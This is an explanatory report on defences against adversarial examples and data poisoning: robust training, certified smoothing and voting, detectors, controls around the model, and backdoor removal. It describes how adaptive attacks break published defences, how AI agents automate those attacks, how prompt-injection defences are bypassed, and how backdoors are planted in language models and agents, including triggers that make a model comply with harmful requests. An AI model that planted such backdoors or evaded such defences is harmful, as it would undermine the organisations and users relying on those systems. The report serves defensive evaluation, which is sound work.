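Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with an ordinary model's. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, with the limit of 8, the robust models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. The average loss was 17.9 points on ImageNet and 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

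Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models use better network designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design, the average losses fell to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These estimates are rougher because about half of the matches across the whole collection used only a related design.

Averages include many old models, and the newest ones lose less accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than RobustBench's undefended model. However, the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate, so an organisation that could have used it would lose 5.8 points by choosing the defended model, and would get about 63 of every 1,000 ordinary images wrong instead of 5. The relevant comparison is with the model the organisation would otherwise deploy, which may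 be neither of these. Whether the protection justifies the extra mistakes also depends on how often attacks happen and how serious each error is.

Designers can reduce the loss of accuracy by combining models. MixedNUTS, for example, mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It is more accurate on clean images than the undefended model in the table, but its robust accuracy is four percentage points below the leading model's, and it must run two networks for every image.

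### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The main method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

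The method works because a small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies. Most copies of the altered image could just as easily have come from the original, so the attacker can shift only a limited number of votes. A small change therefore cannot overturn an answer that wins by a large enough margin.

The noise follows a bell curve whose width is σ. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that the model gives the winning answer to a noisy copy, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. The vote can't change for any alteration smaller than the certified radius

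R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. If all the remaining votes might go to the runner-up, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

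This radius is measured differently from the leaderboard figures above. It is a straight-line distance (*p* = 2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows an attacker to change a single value by almost 82 of the 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 levels each. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the leaderboard's attack, which may change every value by up to 8 levels, a distance of up to 1.74.

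More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the image harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. That radius is small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 colour values, and spreading a distance of 0.5 evenly over them changes each by a third of one brightness level.

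Certification also takes a lot of computation, because the system can only estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the estimate of p_A must stay below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. If the vote is too close, the system can return no answer, and someone has to decide what happens to that input.

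A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A smoothed model could misread an ordinary stop sign and still have a large certified radius around the mistake. The proof also does not cover rotated signs, stickers that exceed the radius, or a model that an attacker has already poisoned.

Other methods can certify the limit that RobustBench uses by calculating how far a change of up to 8 could move the numbers inside the network. One certified model on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the strongest known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is very close to the true worst case. The model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, however, so an organisation that wanted this guarantee would have to accept wrong answers on more than half of ordinary images.

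### Filtering and detection

Some defences inspect or clean a model's inputs without changing the trained model. They are attractive to organisations that have bought a model and can't retrain it.

Filters are meant to remove the attacker's change before classification, for instance by blurring an image or reducing its number of colours. Suppose a filter rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. If the original pixel is 100 and the attacker raises it to 103, both become 96 and the change disappears. An attacker who knows about the filter can raise the pixel to 105 instead, which rounds to 112, so the filter turns a change of 5 into a difference of 16.

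Detectors are designed to recognise and reject adversarial examples. An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

False alarms can also make a detector impractical, even if it catches most attacks. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, it will flag 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs. Staff would have to check more than 100 alarms to find each attack. Reports on a detector should therefore give its false-alarm rate as well as the share of attacks it catches.

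### Why published results keep falling

Many defences looked strong in their original papers because they were tested with attacks that didn't suit them. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. A filter that rounds its input can make this gradient zero or useless, so the attack fails even though harmful changes to the input still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

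An adaptive attacker can get around the obstacle by replacing the blocked part of the system with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, then checking the result on the real system. The attacker can also attack a similar model that has useful gradients and transfer the result, or use a search that needs no gradients.

*MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The method takes an adversarially trained model and suppresses small variations in its internal signals, on the theory that attackers exploit these variations. Added to one CIFAR-10 model, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench now lists that version at 68.94%, about two points below the original model, because an attack using a smooth approximation of the added component did more damage.

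The same thing happened when the component was added to two stronger models. On CIFAR-10, the leading model with the component scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the stronger attack, below the 73.71% it scored without the component. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original model's 42.66%. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack scores and so ranks MeanSparse first on both tests. The best ImageNet result, 62.12%, also comes from a MeanSparse model tested with AutoAttack, so it may be a few points too high.

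Other corrections have been much larger. One defence's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% after evaluators added attacks transferred from the model it was based on. Another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Four published defences near the bottom of the leaderboard have less than 1.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. Adversarial training has held up better, perhaps because it changes what the model learns and leaves the gradient available to attackers. An organisation comparing defences should therefore give more weight to a modest score that has survived several adaptive attacks than to a high score from the paper that proposed the defence.

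### Automating the attacks

Adaptive testing used to require a specialist who could read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of this work AI agents could do. They collected 51 implementations of defences from real research code, plus 24 simplified ones from a course on attacking machine-learning systems. Each agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change them. It counted as breaking a defence if it pushed robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy, or below 45% for a model with a clean accuracy of 90%.

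In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. In the version that Carlini and colleagues presented at a conference that July, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model in that comparison, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79% respectively. In the earlier tests, an attack on one defence cost between about $0.50 and $4, far less than a specialist's time would cost.

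These figures measure the agents' skill, and they understate how many of the defences are weak. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old edition of the TensorFlow software library. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that edition, so their failure doesn't show that those defences are secure. On the other hand, some implementations may not have used the best settings for their defence, so breaking one doesn't conclusively refute the method.

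The scores are also more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a lot since. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. An organisation should now assume that outsiders can run a competent adaptive test cheaply, at least if they can get hold of the defended model. The organisation can use the same agents to test a defence before paying for it.

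Published research can also be hard to use. Carlini and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different papers on defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions.

### Defences against prompt injection

Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and attempts to elicit harmful answers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

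Some newer defences do better, often by making the system less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for AI agents with attacks that adapt to the defence. In one of its two sets of tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 25.0% with a filter called PIGuard. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against PIGuard more often than fixed ones. Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take, resisted the adaptive attacks well, but the agent completed fewer than 7% of its tasks. Another defence, ROPE, also resisted them and preserved much more of the agent's usefulness.

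An organisation should therefore test a prompt-injection defence on its own ordinary tasks as well as on attacks. Progent kept its agents useful in the other set of tasks, so a result from one workload may not apply to another. Designs that remove the exposure altogether are a form of avoidance.

### Controls around the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should look first at controls in the system around a model, because these can make attacks harder without lowering the model's accuracy. They support this mainly with reasoning and case studies. The table shows how each control might help and the evidence for it.

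| Control | Intended effect on evasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access barriers | Attackers must identify themselves, pay or steal an account before sending inputs. | Recommended; no direct measurement. |
| Query limits | Attackers get fewer attempts. | Recommended; no direct measurement. |
| Limited output detail | Attackers can't see how close a failed attempt came. | Recommended; no direct measurement. |
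| Hand-written rules | Some harmful decisions are blocked even if the model is fooled. | Recommended; no direct measurement. |
| Frequent retraining | A prepared attack stops working when the model changes. | Recommended; the study cited for it tested something else. |
| Random audits | The organisation learns how common attacks could be. | Statistical reasoning supports the estimate; audits don't block an attack. |

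The most relevant measurements compare attackers by how much they know. Raff and colleagues report that grey-box attacks in realistic settings succeed at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which studied attackers who can't query the target model.

One of its examples is a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool the model but couldn't test attacks on it. The attacker would have to collect other images, train a substitute model and design an attack against the substitute, hoping it would also work on the hospital's model. Richards and colleagues varied how much training data and how many classes the two models shared. They assumed the attacker had guessed the right network design, which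 probably made the attacks more successful than they would be in practice.

The 33% figure needs qualifying. Richards and colleagues also report one result of 35%, for models that shared half their classes and three quarters of the data for those classes. They define success as the drop in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points. If accuracy fell from 70% to 35%, they would record a success rate of 35%, even though the model had lost half its correct answers. The 100% figure doesn't appear to come from a matching white-box test in the same study, although it is consistent with the undefended CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell to zero.

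The attacks could also change each pixel value by up to 0.3, which is about 77 brightness levels if values run from 0 to 1, compared with a limit of 8 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Attackers restricted to smaller changes would presumably do worse. The results support the general claim that evasion is harder when attackers don't know the model and its data, but an organisation shouldn't use 33% as an estimate of its own risk.

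It is difficult to predict how much harder the attack becomes. On one set of images, attacks worked better when the two models had fewer classes in common, the opposite of what one would expect. This uncertainty may deter an attacker who has only one chance, since a failed attempt could alert the defender. But Richards and colleagues designed a variant of the attack that gives more consistent results, so a determined attacker could remove some of the uncertainty.

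Adversarial training was less helpful in this setting than in the leaderboard tests. When both the attacker's and the victim's models were adversarially trained, the victim's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 points lower than when neither was. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training fits the model too closely to the attacks used in training, which came from the same classes and data. They used a fast, single-step form of training, so stronger methods might do better. Still, an organisation whose attackers can't see the model should test adversarial training against transferred attacks before accepting its drawbacks.

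**Frequent retraining.** Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model regularly, such as every quarter, so that attacks expire. They also cite the transfer study by Richards and colleagues here, but it didn't test retraining, and two of its results give some reason to doubt the idea. On CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, attacks transferred better when the models shared more data, with correlations of about 0.8. A bank's new fraud detector will usually share most of its training data with the previous one, so an attack on the old version may well work on the new one. Retraining could work better if the bank also changes the features or the model's design. The bank can test this by saving attacks that worked on the old version and trying them on the new one.

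**Access and queries.** Requiring a credit card or a security key makes it more expensive to practise on a model and gives the organisation an identity to investigate. This can't help much if customers run the model on their own machines. Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found text that it associated with harmless files. Adding that text to malware made Cylance classify the malware as safe. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies in cases like this.

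Limits on queries slow down attackers who learn by trial and error. If an attack needs 5,000 attempts and each account gets 100 a day, the attack takes 50 days with one account but only one day with fifty, so the limit is much stronger when accounts are hard to obtain. Reducing output detail also slows these attackers down. A fraudster who sees the detector's score fall from 0.90 to 0.88 knows the last change helped, but one who sees only "declined" both times learns much less. Neither control stops an attack prepared entirely on a substitute model, because that attacker needs no practice queries.

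**Hand-written rules.** A bank could hold every payment above $5,000 to a new recipient, whatever its detector decides. Fooling the detector would then not be enough to steal a large sum at once. A fraudster might split the money into smaller payments, so the bank would also need a limit on the total. Raff and colleagues point out that people can work out how someone would get around a rule like this much more easily than they can with a neural network. The rule will also delay honest payments, and the bank should measure those delays just as it would measure a loss of clean accuracy.

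In a **random audit**, the organisation has people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the organisation can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all decisions. The 0.1% comes from dividing 3 by the number of decisions checked, which is a quick rule of thumb. At a bank with a million payments a month, almost 1,000 of them could still be attacks. The estimate also assumes that reviewers can recognise an attack, which is easier for a payment that the customer later disputes than for an image with changes too small to notice.

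## How well does mitigation work against poisoning?

An organisation can check data before training, limit how much any one record influences the model during training, and look for backdoors and try to remove them afterwards. Data checks take few resources but do little against records that were poisoned before they arrived. Some training methods come with a proof that they resist poisoning, but on photographs the proof may cover only a handful of poisoned items. Several backdoors described in 2026 survived attempts to remove them. Researchers disagree about whether most organisations need to worry about poisoning.

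### Checking and signing data

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled it since. A digital signature makes that record hard to falsify. It is a code calculated from a piece of data and a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone without the key changes the data.

Raff and colleagues recommend signing each item together with its label. Suppose a bank signs a payment together with the label "fraud". If an intruder changes the label to "honest" or edits the amount, the signature fails at the next check, and the bank can leave the record out of training. The signature needs to cover both parts. The solar-power company that Mauri and Damiani studied signed only its sensor readings, which left the labels unprotected.

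A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since the bank signed it. An attacker can still alter an item before labellers see it, or get a job as a labeller and enter false labels. The fraud ring in the bank example doesn't need to break in, because its payments are real and reached the bank in the usual way. If nobody reports them as fraud, the bank will label them "honest" and sign them.

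Signatures still limit the damage, because an attacker who can't alter old records can affect only new ones. Once the bank discovers the poisoning, it can retrain on the last version of the data it trusts, but it needs to know roughly when the attack began. If it learns in September that the poisoning started in March, it has to discard six months of records or check them one by one.

Having several people label each item limits the harm a dishonest labeller can do. Suppose two of the bank's ten labellers work for the fraud ring. If one randomly chosen person labels each payment, the ring controls 20% of the labels. If three randomly chosen people label each payment and the majority decides, the ring controls a label only when both of its labellers receive the payment. Both are in 8 of the 120 possible groups of three, so the ring controls about 7% of the labels. The bank pays for three times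 as much labelling. Extra labellers don't help when the attacker alters an item but leaves its label correct, for example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog.

Raff and colleagues support these controls with reasoning and don't measure how many attacks they stop.

Data from the public web is harder to sign, because the people who train a model often didn't collect the data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten image datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years later, and may receive something different from what the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers include a hash of every image, a short code that changes if the image does, so that users can discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the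 ten datasets adopted such checks.

Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as pictures a website has resized, so users lose some good data. Like signatures, hashes can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

Other datasets consist of periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. For these, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the pages in a random order, so that attackers can't time their edits, or waiting before including new edits, so that moderators have time to reverse malicious ones. Not using such data at all would be a form of avoidance.

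### Removing outliers

If an organisation can't trust its sources, it can look for suspicious items in the training data. In outlier removal, also called data sanitisation, software scores every item by how unusual it is, discards the most unusual (perhaps 5% of each class), and trains the model on the rest. The score might be the item's distance from the centre of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbours, or how badly a preliminary model fits it.

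*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these filtering methods assume poisoned items lie far from clean ones. An attacker who knows about the filter can craft poisoned items that are close to clean data.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to get past five such filters. One method was to place poisoned items close together. For example, a filter that discards any payment far from its fifth-nearest neighbour would discard a single strange payment but keep six identical ones, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. This method works less well against filters based on the centre of a class, since a few extra items barely move the centre. For those filters, Koh and colleagues used an optimisation method to search within the permitted distance for the items that would do the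 most harm.

In each test below, the attacker added poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean training data, and the defender used outlier removal.

| Task | Test error without poisoning | Test error with 3% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam (Enron emails) | 3% | 24% |
| Classifying film reviews (IMDB) | 12% | 29% |
| Telling dogs from fish in photographs | 1% | 8% |
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | Low | Almost unchanged |

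On the Enron emails, mistakes rose from about 30 to 240 per 1,000 messages. Poisoning did much less damage on the handwritten digits. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters protect that dataset against small amounts of poisoning, possibly because its classes are easy to separate. An organisation therefore can't assume that a filter that worked on one dataset will work on another.

The filter that limited distance from the class centre was essential, because without it an attacker could have changed the model almost arbitrarily. The attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on the overall pattern of the data.

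The experiments favoured the attacker in several ways. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers, and no person looked at the data. But the attacker needed 3% of the data to be poisoned, which would be 30,000 payments for a bank that trains on a million. The filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, so outlier removal probably does stop attackers who haven't planned for it.

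### Training many models and taking a vote

A different approach is to accept that some of the data may be poisoned and limit its effect on the model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certified defence of this kind.

1. A fixed rule assigns each training item to one of *k* parts. The rule uses only the content of the item, so adding one item can't move others to different parts.
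2. The organisation trains a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, every model votes, and the most common answer wins.

The proof depends on each item being in only one part. If an attacker inserts or deletes an item, only one model changes, so at most one vote changes. The worst possible change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned items that the vote can tolerate is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

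ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the vote counts for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models. For one payment, 80 vote "fraud" and 20 vote "honest", and ties go to "honest". The formula gives (80 − 20 − 1) / 2 = 29.5, which rounds down to 29. If 29 poisoned records each change one vote from "fraud" to "honest", the result is 51 to 49 and the bank still stops the payment. A thirtieth would produce a tie, and the payment would go through. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may end up in a different part, so the result is guaranteed to hold against only 14 altered records.

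The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of poisoned items at which half of the test images still have a correct answer that the attack provably can't change.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Clean accuracy | Type of poisoning | Poisoned items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | Any | 448 |
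| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | Any | 509 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | Any | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | Any | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | Any | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 89.02% | Changed labels only | 392 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 400 | 95.80% | Changed labels only | 176 |

Nine images are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the defence greatly reduces clean accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model is about 95% accurate, although network design explains part of the difference. When the training set is split into 50 parts, each model learns from about 1,000 images and is only 56% accurate on its own. Using more parts adds votes but makes each model less accurate. With 250 parts, the votes are closer, so the tolerance falls to five images.

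The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general visual features from all the images without their labels. Each model uses the labels in its own part of the data only for the final step. This version suits an organisation that trusts its images but not its labellers.

All the figures are guaranteed minimums, so a real attacker may need many more items. The guarantee applies to each test image separately, and an attacker could choose different poison for each. The guarantee covers backdoors planted through the training data, but not ordinary evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to change the vote.

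### Improving the certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item in several models in a structured way, which gives a better guarantee than splitting the data into strictly separate parts. However, if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when each model learns as much as possible from limited data. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

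Levine and Feizi assume that a single poisoned item can change a model's vote to any answer, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest an attacker must change to overturn the vote. Suppose three models vote "fraud" and two vote "honest", so the attacker needs to change one vote. Under Levine and Feizi's assumption, one false label is enough. But if the weakest "fraud" model needs 40 false labels to change its answer, the vote tolerates 39.

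On CIFAR-10, the method certified the median image against 219 label changes with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it certified 356 with 12 parts and only 82 with 1,200. Organisations may therefore not need to train hundreds of models. The CIFAR-10 figures are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with a different type of model, so they are mainly evidence about the effect of the number of parts. The main calculation covers only changed labels and is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider.

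Voting among several models can take less computing time than one large model during training, but more during use. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested voting on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures and made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying 50,000 images took about 78 seconds instead of 14. Under the standard calculation, 16 models also can't tolerate more than eight poisoned images, however decisive the vote, because the limit is half the number of models.

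### Voting with language models

Language models are harder to protect by voting because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes between proving that an attack can't change the output at all and proving that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

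For the second kind of proof, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing among 150 software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool.

The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This shows that fine-tuning on small parts of the data is useful, but a bank deciding whether to use the defence would want to compare it with one model fine-tuned on all the data. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel could reduce the time, but the bank would have to pay for the extra hardware.

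Guarantees that the text will not change at all are much weaker. For one of the models tested, plain voting among 20 models certified an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer against one poisoned example and half a token against nine.

Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach language models which answers people prefer. The attack, meant to make models mention a chosen topic such as a company, succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. They used an existing attack, so one designed to beat the vote might do better. The defence also covers only the fine-tuning data. If someone had already poisoned the original model, every copy in the vote would start out poisoned.

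### Combining updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the central server never sees the participants' data, so it can't filter or divide it. The server usually averages the updates they send, which lets one participant shift the result by any amount. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 to one parameter. The average is 10.8, although four of the five proposed about 1.

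Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values distort less. One option is the median, which is 1.0 for the five changes. Another is to drop the highest and lowest values and average the rest, which gives about 1.03.

An attacker can respond by sending 1.1 every time. Each update looks honest, but together they push the model in one direction. Honest updates may also differ widely, for example because one hospital treats mostly children. The server may then ignore a useful update while accepting a carefully chosen malicious one. If attackers control more than half of the participants, they can set the median.

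### Finding and removing backdoors

An organisation that buys or downloads a finished model can look for a backdoor even if it has no access to the training data. One method takes each possible answer and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces that answer almost every time. Most answers should require large changes. If a tiny coloured square makes an image classifier label nearly everything "speed limit", the square is probably a trigger. In the bank's detector, the same search might find that changing the last two digits of an amount to 37 makes most fraudulent payments look honest.

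The search is much harder for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases. The defender may also not know what to look for, because a backdoor could make the model write insecure code or send a file rather than give one fixed answer.

If the organisation has the training data, it can examine how the model represents each item internally. Poisoned items may form a separate group within their class because the model learned to use the trigger instead of the normal features. As with outlier removal, an attacker can try to design poisoned items that resemble clean ones.

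Organisations usually try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data, in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger. They can also prune the model, deleting connections that contribute little to its performance on ordinary inputs. Both methods are easy to apply to a suspect model because neither requires the organisation to identify the trigger.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested removal on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data so that a chosen object would redirect the arm.

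| Defence | How often the backdoor still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, 1,000 steps | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, 5,000 steps | 73.4% |
| Compressing the camera images | 75.2% |
| Blurring the camera images | 72.6% |

Even these small improvements probably overstate the effect on the backdoor. The robot's success on ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to between 90.2% and 94.6%, so some of the triggered movements may have failed only because the robot had become clumsier.

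*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found a similar problem in the part of an AI search agent that selects documents. Before any defence, the agent scored 54.0 out of 100 on ordinary questions and 25.6 on questions containing the trigger. A large gap remained after fine-tuning on clean data, with or without pruning 30% of the connections first. Longer training didn't consistently help.

The researchers also tried planting their own backdoor and then training the model to forget it, hoping this would remove the attacker's backdoor too. The planted trigger went from working every time to never working, but the attacker's backdoor survived. A defender who checked only the planted trigger would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

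Both papers propose new attacks, so the researchers had reason to choose ones that survive removal. Older or cruder backdoors may be easier to remove, but an organisation usually doesn't know which kind it has.

### How realistic is poisoning?

Raff and colleagues doubt that most companies need to worry about poisoning. They rate it "unrealistic", meaning unlikely unless the company is negligent, for attackers with partial or minimal knowledge of the model, and "impractical" for attackers with full knowledge. In their comparison of costs, they put the probability of a poisoning attack at about zero, a figure they say is based partly on their own judgement.

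They argue that poisoning often fails, that companies can check their suppliers and return to older data, and that anyone able to alter a large amount of data probably has easier ways to do harm. To support the first claim, they cite a study of people who alter their own online photographs to confuse facial-recognition systems, which is a different problem from a fraud ring trying to corrupt a bank's detector. They also found no real-world examples involving attackers with partial or minimal knowledge, but they had excluded cases in which people carried out the attack without an algorithm, such as Microsoft's Tay.

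Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could poison large public datasets that consist of web addresses by buying expired domain names and replacing the images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

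An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy. Moderators usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever was on the page at the time, and an attacker can predict that time to the minute.

Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.01% of the training data, so the amounts an attacker could control were large enough to matter. But some of those experiments assumed that the attacker controlled both images and captions, whereas the owner of an expired domain controls only the images. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could gain access cheaply, but they did not poison a commercial model, and in 2023 they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. Their prices date from 2022, before some publishers added hashes.

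In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which gives evidence that attackers may need far less data than people had assumed. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever it read the trigger.

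The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

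Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

These results weaken the argument that an attacker must alter a large amount of data. They also show that the certificates are far from protecting a large language model. Under the standard calculation, a vote needs at least 500 models to tolerate 250 inserted documents, and a developer would have to train each model from scratch on a small share of the text.

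However, the gibberish backdoor was a nuisance rather than a way to steal money or data. A filter might well catch documents full of random tokens. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the data themselves, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get such documents past a developer's checks. They also noted that the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

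Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stage of training, when developers train a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addressed this gap in October. The researchers poisoned the initial training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put them through complete, clean later training, including reinforcement learning, to make agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoors survived this later training. This is more worrying than a backdoor that produces gibberish, because these agents can do direct damage. However,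 the models were small, and the researchers again added the poison themselves.

Raff and colleagues' conclusion still seems reasonable for a company that trains on records its own staff create and check. It is harder to defend for a bank whose fraud detector learns from payments that anyone can make, because outsiders create part of the training data. It is also doubtful for a company that fine-tunes a downloaded language model, because the model may have a backdoor learned from web pages the company has never seen, even if the company signs every record of its own.

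## When can the risk be avoided?

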